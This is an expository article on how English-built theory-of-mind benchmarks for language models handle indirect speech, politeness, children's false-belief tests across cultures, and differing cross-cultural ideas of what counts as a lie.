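# Theory-of-mind benchmarks built in English: what they miss in other languages and cultures

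## How theory-of-mind benchmarks work and why indirect speech complicates them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees, and psychologists have since built dozens of tests of it for children, autistic people and patients with brain disease. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. If you are standing by a closed window and a friend remarks that it's a bit hot in here, you infer that she wants the window open, though she mentioned only the temperature, and you open it.

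Since about 2017, computer scientists have given the same kinds of test to language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions and hold conversations. These tests are called benchmarks. Each is a fixed set of questions, or items, with an answer key that lists the answers scored as correct. It hardly matters who writes the key for an arithmetic item, but the key for an item about why a girl thanked her parents for a present she disliked reflects the writer's own sense of manners. Most of the writers so far have worked in English or from tests first written in English.

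### Three items and their answer keys

The false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, tests whether someone can work out what a character wrongly believes after missing a change. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple version. Person 1 and Person 2 enter the master bedroom, where there is an onion in a bottle. Person 2 leaves. Person 1 moves the onion to the pantry. The question is where Person 2 will look for the onion, and the correct answer is the bottle. A second question, about where the onion really is, checks that the reader followed the story.

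To answer correctly, a reader has to work out which events Person 2 saw and set aside their own knowledge of where the onion went. The expected answer is correct only if Person 2 noticed the onion, heard nothing about the move and still expects things to stay where they were. These assumptions concern eyesight and memory and have little to do with manners, but they can still fail. Strachan and colleagues tested altered versions of the task, some with transparent containers, that models had failed in earlier work. The models did poorly again, but the 757 people who took the altered items also failed on half of the alterations.

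Manners matter far more in the faux pas test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in 1999. It measures whether someone notices that a speaker has unintentionally said something hurtful or awkward. In one story, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, says, "Oh, those curtains are horrible", and hopes aloud that Jill will replace them. Jill asks whether Lisa likes the rest of the room. The reader then answers four questions. The first two are whether somebody said something they should not have said and what it was. The third checks a detail of the plot. The fourth, which matters most, is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer to the first question is always yes, and to the fourth always no. Under the original rules, a person has to get all four right to score.

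Nothing in the story supports the first "yes". As Strachan and colleagues point out, the reader has to supply the rule that you don't criticise a friend's new curtains. Someone whose friends speak bluntly about each other's furniture may hear honest advice. Someone who thinks a guest should never criticise a host's room, whether the curtains are old or new, may hear rudeness rather than a slip. Even in the study, several native English speakers answered no to the first question because they thought a speaker who had forgotten something had done nothing wrong. The researchers ended up scoring only the last question.

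Results from other countries suggest that this problem matters. *Culture shapes our understanding of others’ thoughts and emotions* covers 587 people in 12 countries. After adjustment for age, gender and education, differences between countries accounted for more than 20% of the variance in both recognising emotions and inferring mental states. *The impact of culture on neuropsychological performance*, which appears to describe the same project, identifies the tests as a short set of photographed faces and a modified faux pas test. It seems more plausible that many of these people were applying a different rule about what one may say than that nations differ in how well they infer mental states, though familiarity with tests could also play a part. Clinicians already make allowances for such differences. Russell, Greaves and colleagues (2020), in *Social cognition impairment in genetic frontotemporal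 dementia within the GENFI cohort*, gave a cartoon faux pas test and a face test to families at sites in nine countries, and they adjusted the faux pas scores for language but not the face scores.

The white-lie item comes from Francesca Happé's Strange Stories (1994). According to *What Do You Have in Mind?*, her original set had 24 test stories and 6 control stories, with two questions after each test story: was what the character said true, and why did they say it? Mukherjee and Chang reprint the best-known story in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind* (2024). Helen has waited all year to ask for a rabbit at Christmas. With the whole family standing round, she opens a big box and finds a boring old set of encyclopedias. Her parents ask how she likes it, and she says, "It's lovely, thank you. It's just what I wanted."

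The expected answers are that this was not true and that Helen wanted to spare her parents' feelings. Scorers give 0, 1 or 2 points, with full marks for an explanation that covers what the characters think as well as what they feel. "Because that's what you say when you get a present" earns little or nothing, since it doesn't mention anyone's thoughts or feelings, though it may be a more accurate account of why many children say it. The expected answers also depend on a setting where the givers watch the child unwrap the present, expect an immediate opinion and would take an honest one badly.

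Researchers who adapt the story for another country tend to change surface details but leave that scene alone. The Chinese version in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* changed Christmas to a birthday and gave the characters Chinese names. These changes were sensible, but they don't establish whether a Chinese child in that position would be telling a white lie (a false statement made to spare someone's feelings or keep relations smooth) or just saying what is expected.

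### From psychology tests to model benchmarks

Computer scientists began with false belief, which suits automatic scoring. In 2017 Erin Grant and colleagues built ToM-bAbi, a set of short generated stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test, a 1985 version of the task in which one doll moves another's marble. Two years later Matthew Le and colleagues refined it into ToMi, the source of the onion item. FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues released in 2023, uses conversations that continue after some characters leave, with some 10,000 questions about who knows what. NegotiationToM followed in 2024 with bargaining dialogues and questions about what each side wants, believes and is trying to do. ToMi, FANToM and NegotiationToM were all originally in English. For XToM, Chan and colleagues translated material from them into Chinese, German, French and Japanese.

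*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) brought social stories into the field in large numbers. It covers eight tasks from psychology, including false belief, Strange Stories and faux pas, with 2,860 multiple-choice questions written from scratch so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Prior exposure was a reasonable worry, since Mukherjee and Chang found that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, was near perfect on a set of 16 Strange Stories and controls that had been in print for years.

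ToMBench is also the main reason not to describe all theory-of-mind benchmarks as English. It was written in Chinese, using ideas from posts on Zhihu, Weibo, Reddit and Twitter, then translated into English by GPT-4, and every item was checked by hand. Twenty Chinese-speaking graduate students answered the same items to provide a human baseline, averaging 85.4% across the tasks. ToMBench uses this score for both languages, citing an earlier study that found no significant effect of culture or language on theory-of-mind performance among native English and native Chinese speakers.

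After discussion, the authors agreed on 98.2% of the faux pas questions, while the students, who came from the same language community, chose the keyed answer 80.4% of the time. Some of the gap must be due to tiredness or carelessness, because the same students scored only 86.8% on the false belief questions, which depend little on manners. Still, agreement among the people who write an answer key is weak evidence that others in their language community would choose the same answers, let alone readers of the English half.

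Most theory-of-mind benchmarks, though not all, are in English. Chan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that evaluation remained "largely limited to English". Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, arguing that the scenarios and norms in all the major benchmarks predominantly reflect Western contexts. Their claim is too broad for stories that Chinese authors wrote in Chinese. It fits the test designs better, since ToMBench closely follows the definitions and examples in the original psychology papers.

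Newer benchmarks still use those designs. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) traces tests of false beliefs about location to Wimmer and Perner, and tests of white lies to Happé. Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) built *TactfulToM*, an English benchmark, around Happé's white-lie questions and took names from a list of popular American names. In another of Happé's stories, a mother brings her daughter a favourite meal, gets no thanks, and says that's what she calls politeness. *CogToM* (2026) has what is evidently the same story, with a child called Anming who keeps watching television and doesn't say thank you. Test-takers must explain why Mom said this, and the item works only where people consider it rude for a child to take a meal from her mother without thanking her.

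### Saying one thing and conveying another

Unlike the onion item, Jill's and Helen's stories depend on conversation, so a reader has to work out what the speaker meant by the words. The standard account of that step comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate and, by default, to follow four maxims. Speakers are expected to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), to avoid saying what they believe is false or have no evidence for (quality), to be relevant (relation), and to be clear, brief and orderly (manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. Grice called this meaning an implicature, which the speaker conveys without saying it and the listener infers from context.

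Suppose Maya asks Tom to dinner on Friday and Tom says, "I have an exam on Saturday morning." Her question was about Friday and his answer is about Saturday, but she assumes the answer is relevant. She knows that people study the night before an exam and that studying rules out a long dinner, so she concludes that he is declining. Tom never said no, so he could still add "but I'd love to come" without contradicting himself.

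Maya's conclusion depends on knowledge that Tom's sentence doesn't contain. She has to know what exams demand of people, and that people like her and Tom mention an obstacle as a way of refusing, not as a request to move dinner to Saturday. Without the second piece of knowledge, she can reason flawlessly and still reach the wrong answer.

Grice's scheme also separates Tom from Helen. Tom openly breaks the maxim of relation and wants Maya to notice, while Helen breaks the maxim of quality and hopes that her parents won't notice. Many polite formulas fit neither description. Someone who says "Oh, you shouldn't have" on receiving a present is not reproaching the giver or deceiving anyone. An author who writes an item about such a remark has to decide whether to key it as a lie, a hint or a ritual, and the story may not make clear which is right. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language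 understanding in humans and language models* (2022), which tests white lies, indirect requests and irony in English, acknowledges that its keyed answers are "correct" only in the sense of a normative evaluation, and that people vary widely in how they use non-literal language.

### Face, and whether politeness is a choice

Grice explains how Maya can understand Tom. Why Tom didn't simply say no is a separate matter, and the most influential answer is that of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987). Their central notion is face, the public standing and freedom from imposition that politeness protects. A refusal threatens Maya's standing, because it suggests that her company isn't worth an evening. A request threatens her freedom, because it tries to get her to do something. Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers estimate the weight of such a threat by adding three quantities:

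W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in that culture. With made-up scores from 1 to 5, declining dinner with a close friend might have a weight of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and declining the same dinner with one's department head a weight of 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. As the weight rises, speakers move from plain statements to softened wording, then to hints whose meaning they can deny, and finally to saying nothing.

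The formula allows for cultural differences. Two communities may disagree about how much power a teacher has, or how large an imposition an invitation is, so the same words between the same two characters can be normal in one place and cold in another. But Brown and Levinson took the calculation itself to be universal, with an individual speaker choosing a strategy to protect somebody's face.

Sachiko Ide objected in 1989 that much of Japanese politeness involves no such choice. A speaker of Japanese has to pick a verb form that fits the relationship to the listener, even for a remark that threatens nobody. Yoshiko Matsumoto's example was "today is Saturday", which has plain, polite and very polite versions, none of them neutral. Ide called this side of politeness *wakimae*, or discernment, which means showing that one knows one's place in the situation. Yueguo Gu made a related case in 1990,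 describing Chinese politeness as a set of social norms, such as humbling oneself and elevating the other, and arguing that a person who ignores them invites censure. Gu also noted that a Chinese host who presses an invitation after the guest has declined isn't usually imposing, whereas Brown and Levinson's theory implies that each repetition adds to the threat.

The objection can be overstated. Barbara Pizziconi argued in 2003 that Japanese speakers also use honorifics strategically, and English speakers have little choice about "thank you". But if politeness is even partly obligatory, it matters for test items, because a form that everyone must use tells a listener little about what a particular speaker feels. The Strange Stories question "why did she say that?" calls for a private motive, and sometimes the accurate answer is that anyone would have said it. Motives can also be hard to separate.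 In a white-lie item in *CogToM*, an Aunt Wang praises a dish, and one of the answer options is that she feared telling the truth would harm her reputation in the community. Where good standing depends on being gracious to others, that motive may be nearly the same as kindness.

The anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between high-context and low-context communication, from *Beyond Culture* (1976), is a popular shorthand for these differences. In high-context communication, most of the message lies in the setting and in what people already know about each other, while in low-context communication most of it is in the words. Writers on business and culture routinely put Japan, China and the Arab countries at the high end and Germany, Scandinavia and the United States at the low end. The evidence for that ranking is thin. Peter Cardon, reviewing the use of Hall's model in 2008, found that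 Hall had never explained how he placed the countries, and Markus Kittler and colleagues concluded in 2011 that later country classifications rested on inadequate evidence too. A single label per country also hides the differences between a village and a capital, a grandmother and a teenager, or a family dinner and a court hearing, so benchmark authors can't use it to decide which answers are correct.

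English speakers also speak indirectly. "We must have lunch sometime" is not an invitation, "how are you?" is rarely a question about health, and the friend by the window never asked anyone to open it. English speakers learn these conventions so early that they can mistake them for plain meaning. Other languages differ in how much ritual and indirect speech they have. They also differ in where they use it, such as in offers of food, payment, compliments, or refusals to a superior, and this difference probably matters more for a test.

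### What a low score can mean

In 2023 GPT-4 did notably worse than people on faux pas stories like Jill's. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, did better than people on these stories, though it trailed them on irony, hints and the Strange Stories. Strachan and colleagues went through the GPT models' errors and found that only two of 349 responses said the speaker had known about the curtains, or the equivalent in another story. Nearly all the rest were some form of "it is unclear from the story". When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. On a fresh set of stories, LLaMA2-70B failed to distinguish remarks that implied the speaker knew from remarks that implied nothing either way, so its high score may have come from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know. Newer models have replaced both, but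 a score alone is still just as hard to interpret.

Indirect speech adds to the difficulty. Suppose an item is set in a community where guests routinely turn down a first offer. A host offers more food, and the guest says, "No, thank you, I'm full." The item asks whether she wants more. If the keyed answer is that she may well, a model that answers no is marked wrong.

The model may fail because it reasons badly and can't distinguish what the guest wants from what she says. If so, it will still fail after someone adds a sentence to the story explaining the custom. If that sentence corrects the answer, the model's reasoning was sound but it didn't know the convention. In practice the two problems can overlap, because knowing a convention includes judging when it applies, and a guest who refuses a third time may really be full.

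The answer key may instead be wrong. Suppose the item's author relied on English habits and keyed the answer as no. A model that applied the local custom and reasoned correctly would be marked wrong, while one that relied on English habits would be marked right. Changing the prompt would not reveal the error. Only answers to the same item from people in that community would, so a human baseline borrowed from speakers of another language, as in the English half of ToMBench, cannot detect it.

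## Children's false-belief tests in China, Hong Kong, Iran and the Pacific

Developmental psychologists ran into this difficulty decades before anyone gave a false-belief task to a language model. In Western samples, most children fail the task at 3 and pass it by 5 or 6. When researchers used it elsewhere, children in some places passed at about the same ages and children in others passed much later. The children who passed later may have come to understand belief later, or they may have been asked what was in effect a different question, or one that children where they lived didn't expect from an adult.

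### Parallel development, sometimes two years or more apart

In 2008 David Liu, Henry Wellman, Twila Tardif and Mark Sabbagh published what was then the most thorough comparison of Chinese and North American children, a meta-analysis pooling the results of many earlier studies. It compared 127 conditions from mainland China and 69 from Hong Kong, which together included more than 3,000 children, with 83 conditions from the United States and 72 from Canada. Each condition was one group of children answering one version of the task.

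In every place, children moved from mostly wrong answers to mostly correct ones as they got older, and their scores rose at roughly the same rate. But children in one place could reach a given level two years or more after children in another.

These differences also appeared within the East and within the West. Hughes, Devine and Wang (2017) point out in *Does Parental Mind‐Mindedness Account for Cross‐Cultural Differences in Preschoolers’ Theory of Mind?* that children in Hong Kong were late compared with North Americans but children in mainland China were not. In her doctoral thesis, *Developing an Understanding of Mind* (2013), Shahaeian cites gaps of up to two years between Canada and Britain and between Japan and Korea.

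The delay in Hong Kong is surprising because children there are more likely than mainland children to have siblings and to speak two languages, and psychologists believe that both help. Unlike English, Cantonese and Mandarin also have a verb for believing something false, which should make the task easier.

### A verb that gives away part of the answer

Suppose a researcher shows a child a box of plasters. The child says there are plasters inside, opens it and finds crayons. The researcher closes the box and asks what the child's mother, who hasn't looked inside, will think is in it. The correct answer is plasters.

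In English the researcher would normally use "think", which leaves open whether the mother is right. In Mandarin she has to choose. *Xiang* is the more neutral verb. *Yiwei* also means "think", but people use it mostly for beliefs they take to be mistaken, and *dang*, roughly "take it that", leans the same way. So she could ask either of these:

*Ta hui xiang hezi li shi shenme?* (What will she think is in the box?)

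*Ta hui yiwei hezi li shi shenme?* (What will she think, probably wrongly, is in the box?)

The child has only two likely answers, plasters and crayons, and knows that the crayons are real. If she hears *yiwei* and knows how adults use it, she can rule out crayons and say plasters without considering what her mother has or hasn't seen, which she can't do if she hears *xiang*.

Kang Lee, David Olson and Nancy Torrance tested this in 1999 by giving Mandarin-speaking children aged 3 to 5 the same false-belief tasks and changing only the verb, with a different group of children for each verb. Children who heard *yiwei* or *dang* did better than those who heard *xiang*. The 2008 meta-analysis also found that marked verbs made the task easier. Two laboratories could therefore report different pass rates for equally able children because one asked with *xiang* and the other with *yiwei*.

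Turkish, like Chinese, has a verb for thinking falsely. *Turkish preschoolers show an advantage in their understanding of their own representational change* (2026), which tested 316 children with a chocolate box full of crayons, contrasts this verb, *sanmak*, with the neutral *düşünmek*. In 2003, Marilyn Shatz and colleagues compared children who spoke Turkish or Puerto Rican Spanish, which both have such verbs, with speakers of English and Brazilian Portuguese. The special verbs helped children on questions that contained them but gave no general advantage on false-belief questions. This suggests that the verbs make a particular question easier without improving children's grasp of belief.

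The obvious remedy is to use the neutral verb, which probably matches English "think" best, but a neutral question can also mislead children. Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie found in 1991 that English-speaking 3-year-olds did better when asked where a character would look *first* for an object. Without that word, some of them may have thought they were being asked where she would have to look to find it. A translator can preserve the meaning of every word and still change how many children misread the question.

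### British and Hong Kong preschoolers with the verb held constant

Hughes and colleagues tried to remove as many of these problems as they could. They tested 120 children in Cambridge and 121 in Hong Kong's New Territories, all aged 3 or 4. The groups were similar in age, sex, number of siblings and non-verbal ability. They also did equally well at retelling a short story, which the researchers used to measure language ability because it doesn't depend on knowing particular words.

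Three bilingual psychologists translated the materials into Cantonese. The questions used only neutral verbs, "look" and "think" in English and *zaau2* and *gok3 dak1* in Cantonese (the numbers mark tones). Each child did four tasks. Two were about a moved object, one was about a plaster box labelled in both languages, and one used a pop-up book in which what looks like an eye turns out to be a spot on a snake.

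The British children still scored 0.47 standard deviations higher, so the average British child would outscore about 68% of the Hong Kong children. Neither the verb nor general language ability can easily explain the gap.

The gap varied widely between tasks, though. Each task was worth two points, and adding up the published averages gives 3.90 out of 8 for the British children and 3.23 for the Hong Kong children. The plaster box accounts for 0.41 of that 0.67-point difference. A dislike of saying that their mother would be wrong probably doesn't explain the Hong Kong children's lower score on it, because the snake book also asked about the mother, and there the groups differed by only 0.09. A statistical check for items that work differently in the two groups found no significant bias, but it is still a concern that most of the difference in "false-belief understanding" comes from one task.

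The researchers attribute the gap between the British and Hong Kong children to a difference in how often their parents remark on a child's mental life, a tendency they call mind-mindedness. Each parent talked about their child for five minutes, and the team counted these remarks. British parents averaged 13.2 and Hong Kong parents 9.0. This difference accounted for the gap between the children in a statistical model that also included parental education, nursery hours and how much the parents said.

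That explanation is plausible, but the study measured parents and children at the same time, so parents may talk more about a child's thoughts because the child talks about them. British parents also said more overall, and mental remarks made up a similar share of what parents said in both places. Within each place, mind-mindedness only weakly predicted a child's score.

In an earlier study, Hughes and another team tested 5- and 6-year-olds in Britain, Italy and Japan and found that an item about a parent lying to her child seemed to put the Italian children at a disadvantage. The item was supposed to measure understanding of belief, but children also had to accept that a parent would lie.

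### Iranian children take two steps in the other order

A test made up only of false-belief items can also miss what children do understand. In 2004 Wellman and Liu published a scale of five tasks, listed here in the order in which American children usually pass them:

1. Diverse desires: two people can want different things.
2. Diverse beliefs: two people can hold different opinions when the child doesn't know who is right, for example about where a lost pet is hiding.
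3. Knowledge access: someone who hasn't looked in a drawer doesn't know what is in it.
4. False belief: someone can believe something that the child knows is untrue.
5. Hidden emotion: someone can feel one thing and show another.

Wellman and other colleagues then gave the scale to children in Beijing. The children passed as many steps as American children of the same age, but they tended to grasp knowledge access before diverse beliefs. This difference may have mundane explanations. The Beijing version of the diverse-beliefs task used a mislaid coat instead of a pet because few of the children knew household pets, and the one-child policy meant that they had no brothers or sisters to argue with.

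Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011), in *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development*, tested both explanations in Iran. They gave the same tasks, with the pet restored, to 58 Farsi-speaking children in Shiraz and 77 English-speaking children in Brisbane, aged 3 to 6 and mostly from middle-class areas. Nearly half the Iranian children had siblings.

The Iranian children followed the Beijing order anyway. This was clearest among children who had passed only one of the two steps. Of the 28 in Iran, 26 had passed knowledge access, while most of the 23 in Australia had passed diverse beliefs. Across all five steps, 74% of the Iranian children fitted the Beijing order exactly and 80% of the Australians fitted the American one. Having a sibling made no difference to the order in either country.

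The Australians passed the false-belief task significantly more often, so a researcher who had used only that task would have concluded that Iranian children were behind. The difference in the total number of steps passed wasn't significant, but it was close (p was just above 0.07), so the totals may not be quite equal. In later work with children up to the age of 9, Shahaeian found that the Iranians understood sarcasm better than the Australians did. They might have scored higher than the Australians on a theory-of-mind test that included more sarcasm.

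In their 2011 paper, Shahaeian and her co-authors attribute the order to upbringing. In their account, many Iranian and Chinese parents stress learning, respect for elders and avoiding open disputes, so a young child hears a good deal about who knows what and less about people disagreeing. They drew this from other research and did not observe the families themselves. For her thesis, Shahaeian later asked Iranian parents how they would handle everyday misbehaviour. The children of those who said they would respond with silence tended to do worse on diverse beliefs. This fits the account but does not establish which causes which.

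The Polish results follow the usual Western order, which is also the American one. Smogorzewska, Szumski and Grygiel (2018), in *Same or different?*, gave the scale to 760 schoolchildren with an average age of 7.7: 243 without disabilities, 249 with mild intellectual disability and 268 with impaired hearing. They translated the tasks closely from English and added pictures. Pass rates fell from step to step in this order in all three groups. Among children with mild intellectual disability, they fell from 69% on diverse desires to 15% on hidden emotion.

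This is useful evidence that translation alone doesn't reorder the steps, and that children who develop more slowly can still take them in the usual order. It is weaker evidence about diverse beliefs and knowledge access, the two steps whose order is reversed in Iran. Among Polish children without disabilities, 82.8% passed diverse beliefs and 80.8% passed knowledge access, almost no difference, because most had mastered both years before. The gap was about 12 points in each of the other two groups. All the children also received the tasks in the expected order of difficulty, so tiredness would have lowered scores on the later steps.

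Poland fits the idea that children in individualist societies follow one order and children in collectivist societies the other, but Indonesia doesn't. Researchers usually class Indonesia as collectivist, yet Smogorzewska and colleagues list it with Australia, Germany and the United States among the countries where children follow the original order. Something more specific than collectivism must be involved, perhaps how often a child hears adults contradict each other.

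### When people avoid stating what others think

All these studies rest on the assumption that a child will find it normal to be asked what somebody thinks, which is doubtful in parts of the Pacific. Anthropologists have reported that people in many societies there say nobody can know what is in another person's mind or heart. Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey brought this work together in 2008 under the name "the opacity of other minds". The doctrine often comes with a rule against speculating aloud about other people's thoughts. Bambi Schieffelin described such a rule among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea.

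Elinor Ochs saw something similar in how Samoan adults spoke to small children in the 1980s. When a toddler says something unintelligible, an American parent often guesses what the child means ("You want the ball?"). Samoan caregivers tended to ignore the remark or have the child repeat it, leaving the child to make the meaning clear.

People in these societies do infer what others think. They keep secrets and suspect each other of lying, which is hard to do without a view of what someone else believes. Rupert Stasch, who worked with the Korowai of Indonesian Papua, argued that the doctrine is largely about authority, because anyone who announces what another person thinks is claiming a right over them. If he is correct, a child has to be presumptuous to answer a false-belief question, which usually comes from an adult the child barely knows.

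Test results from the Pacific are hard to reconcile. In a 2005 study, Tara Callaghan and colleagues gave the same standard false-belief test to children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand, and in every country children began to pass at about 5. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble tested more than 300 children in Samoa and reported in 2013 that performance improved markedly only at around 8, and that a third of those aged 10 to 13 still failed. Henry Dixson and colleagues found in 2018 that children in Vanuatu also passed late, especially in remote villages.

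The late scores could reflect a real delay. Hughes and colleagues mention the view that children should be slower to understand false belief where people consider it inappropriate to guess at mental states, since the children would get less practice talking about them. Children might also know the answer but consider it improper to give, and instead name the object's real location, which they can properly claim to know. Unfamiliarity with tests would produce similar scores, and could explain why village children in Vanuatu did worse than those in town. A pass rate can't distinguish between these explanations, and all of them might apply to the same child.

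### The case for a universal ability

Psychologists who believe that the underlying ability is universal can point to tasks that don't require children to answer questions. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, distinguish tasks that ask the child a direct question from tasks that record the child's spontaneous responses. In a typical spontaneous-response task, an infant watches a woman put a toy in one box. The toy moves to another box while she can't see it. She then reaches for one of the boxes, and infants tend to look longer when she reaches for the one that holds the toy, as if they had expected her to be mistaken. The researchers argue from this evidence that children can attribute false beliefs in their second year, long before they can answer a question about them.

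In 2013 Clark Barrett and colleagues gave three such tasks to young children in rural communities in China, Ecuador and Fiji, and the results resembled those from Western children. On the universalist account, the difference between countries lies in children's ability to handle the question, which includes understanding the verb, holding back their own knowledge and being willing to answer. The parallel lines in the 2008 meta-analysis fit this account, but they fit equally well with the idea that children everywhere learn the same thing from similar experiences.

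The infant findings have become less secure since then. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues reran several of the eye-tracking tests and could not reproduce most of the original results. Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith, whom Hughes and colleagues quote, offer a rival view that mind-reading is a "culture‐specific skill" that novices learn slowly from experts. On this view, infants may have certain expectations about where people will reach without having the understanding that older children show.

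Adults on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people generally avoid speculating about others' thoughts, provide better evidence that people can have the ability and seldom use it. Rita McNamara and colleagues reported in 2019 that Yasawans judged someone who caused harm by accident more harshly than someone who tried to cause harm and failed. The researchers then prompted another group to think about thoughts before judging, and these people were harsher on the failed attempt. A short prompt is unlikely to have taught anyone to reason about intentions, so they probably already could but didn't ordinarily judge people by their intentions.

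On the faux pas test, a Yasawan reader may therefore understand that Lisa didn't know Jill's curtains were new and still not think this excuses her.

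## What speakers of different languages count as a lie

Readers can also agree on what a speaker believed and still disagree about whether she lied. Helen wanted a rabbit, but she tells her parents that the encyclopedias are just what she wanted. Readers who understand this may call her answer a kind lie, call it a lie and wish she had been honest, or say it was good manners and not a lie.

These readers differ over what the word "lie" covers and over what a child may say to her parents. Benchmarks tend to treat these as one question. When researchers ask about them separately, people in different countries mostly agree on what counts as a lie in ordinary cases but disagree about unusual ones. They can disagree about whether a lie is acceptable even in ordinary cases.

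### The parts of an English lie

In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that English speakers have a mental picture of a typical lie, which has three parts:

1. The statement is false.
2. The speaker believes that it is false.
3. The speaker intends to deceive the listener.

On their account, a statement with only one or two of these parts can still be a lie, but it is a poorer example of one, as a penguin is a poor example of a bird.

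To test this, Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of the three parts. After each story, people chose between "a lie", "not a lie" and "I can't say", and said how sure they were that most others would agree. Coleman and Kay turned the two answers into a score from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with 4 for "I can't say". They used the answers of 67 native speakers of American English at a Californian university.

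In one story, a nurse mixes up two patients' charts and mistakenly tells a doctor that a man is there to have his appendix out, when he is there for his tonsils. In another, a sports fan with tickets for a big game calls his boss to say he is sick. He doesn't believe it, but his slight stomach ache turns out to be food poisoning. The Americans rated the fan's statement as more of a lie, giving it 4.61 and the nurse's 2.97. Across the eight stories, the speaker's belief mattered most to them, and whether the statement was actually false mattered least.

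### The same stories in Indonesia, China, Hungary and Russia

Adha (2023), in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, gave versions of these stories to speakers of four other languages. Native speakers helped translate the stories and check the translations by putting them back into English. Some details changed; for example, the Indonesian characters play chess instead of golf. Adha excluded people who misjudged the plain lie or the plain truth, which left 102 Indonesians, 81 Chinese, 110 Hungarians and 119 Russians. Their average scores appear below beside those of Coleman and Kay's Americans.

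| Story | Parts present | American | Hungarian | Russian | Indonesian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man denies eating a cake that he ate | All three | 6.96 | 6.97 | 6.87 | 6.89 | 6.42 |
| A golfer truthfully says who stepped on a ball | None | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 1.90 |
| A boy off to play pool tells his mother he is "going by the candy store", not knowing that it has moved | False, meant to deceive | 3.66 | 2.35 | 3.55 | 5.05 | 5.56 |
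| A girl says she is ill to avoid a test, and turns out to have measles | Believed false, meant to deceive | 5.16 | 5.68 | 5.28 | 3.27 | 5.45 |
| A guest praises a dull party, not expecting his hostess to believe him | False, believed false | 4.70 | 5.37 | 4.96 | 5.25 | 4.42 |
| A woman asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend says only that he has been ill, though she saw him last night | Meant to deceive | 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.66 | 3.22 | 3.26 |
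| A nurse mixes up two patients' charts | False | 2.97 | 2.47 | 3.48 | 4.59 | 5.44 |
| A fan calls in sick, and turns out to have food poisoning | Believed false | 4.61 | 3.45 | 3.28 | 1.63 | 2.57 |

Each part is present in four stories and absent from the other four. Subtracting one average from the other gives a rough measure, in points on the scale, of how much that part counts:

| Part | American | Hungarian | Russian | Indonesian | Chinese |
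|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Believed false | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Meant to deceive | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The intent to deceive counts about equally in all five groups. The speaker's belief counts more than twice as much for the Americans, Hungarians and Russians as for the Indonesians and Chinese, who give more weight to whether the statement is in fact false. Adha concludes that the Indonesians and Chinese may not consider belief at all, and that Western scholars were ethnocentric to include belief in the definition of lying.

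### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

The nurse case is the best evidence for this conclusion. Of the 81 Chinese respondents, 59 called her answer a lie, as did 54 of the 102 Indonesians. If they thought she had made an honest mistake, they were using the word "lie" very differently from most Americans.

Some of them, however, thought the nurse was bluffing, so she knew she might be wrong. One Indonesian wrote that she had pretended to know the answer, and a Chinese respondent called it guesswork. The Chinese wording suggests this reading, because the nurse has mixed up the records and doesn't want to lose her job, but "still" gives an answer. Even one of the Hungarians decided from a similar "nonetheless" that she had done it on purpose.

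The girl with measles also poses a problem for the theory, because 67 of the 81 Chinese respondents called what she told her mother a lie even though it was true. Adha suggests that they were reacting to a child deceiving her parent. The same respondents scored the fan, who deceives only his boss, nearly three points lower, though the reminder at the end of his story that he really was sick may also have lowered his score. If deceiving a parent rather than a boss can raise the score that much, the scale measures disapproval as well as the meaning of "lie".

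The samples are also uneven. The Chinese respondents were students at one private college in the north-west, most of them under 20, and Adha dropped 39 of the original 120 for misjudging a control story. The thesis reports no significance tests. It ranks falsehood above intent for Russians, although the averages above put intent slightly ahead. That ranking is based partly on a count for the party story that totals 139 answers from 119 people.

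How researchers word the answer options can affect the results as much as where they ask. In 2015 John and Angelo Turri told people about Jacob, who thinks his friend Mary is at her brother's house. He tells federal agents that she is at the grocery store, where she happens to be. When people could choose "tried to lie but only thinks he lied", only about 10% said that he had lied. A year later Alex Wiegmann and colleagues reworded the options, and 81% said that he had lied. That fell to 58% when the researchers pointed out that his statement was true. The difference between 10% and 81% is larger than the one between Indonesians and Chinese over the girl with measles, whom 35% and 83% called a liar.

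The word "lie" may not have an exact equivalent in other languages. Japanese speakers also gave most weight to falsehood when Kimihiro Yoshimura tried the stories on them in 1995. But Hiromichi Sakaba pointed out in 2020 that *uso*, the usual Japanese translation of "lie", is also an exclamation, and that people often use it to say something isn't true without accusing anybody. A Japanese speaker who calls the nurse's answer *uso* may have the same view of her as an American who says she didn't lie.

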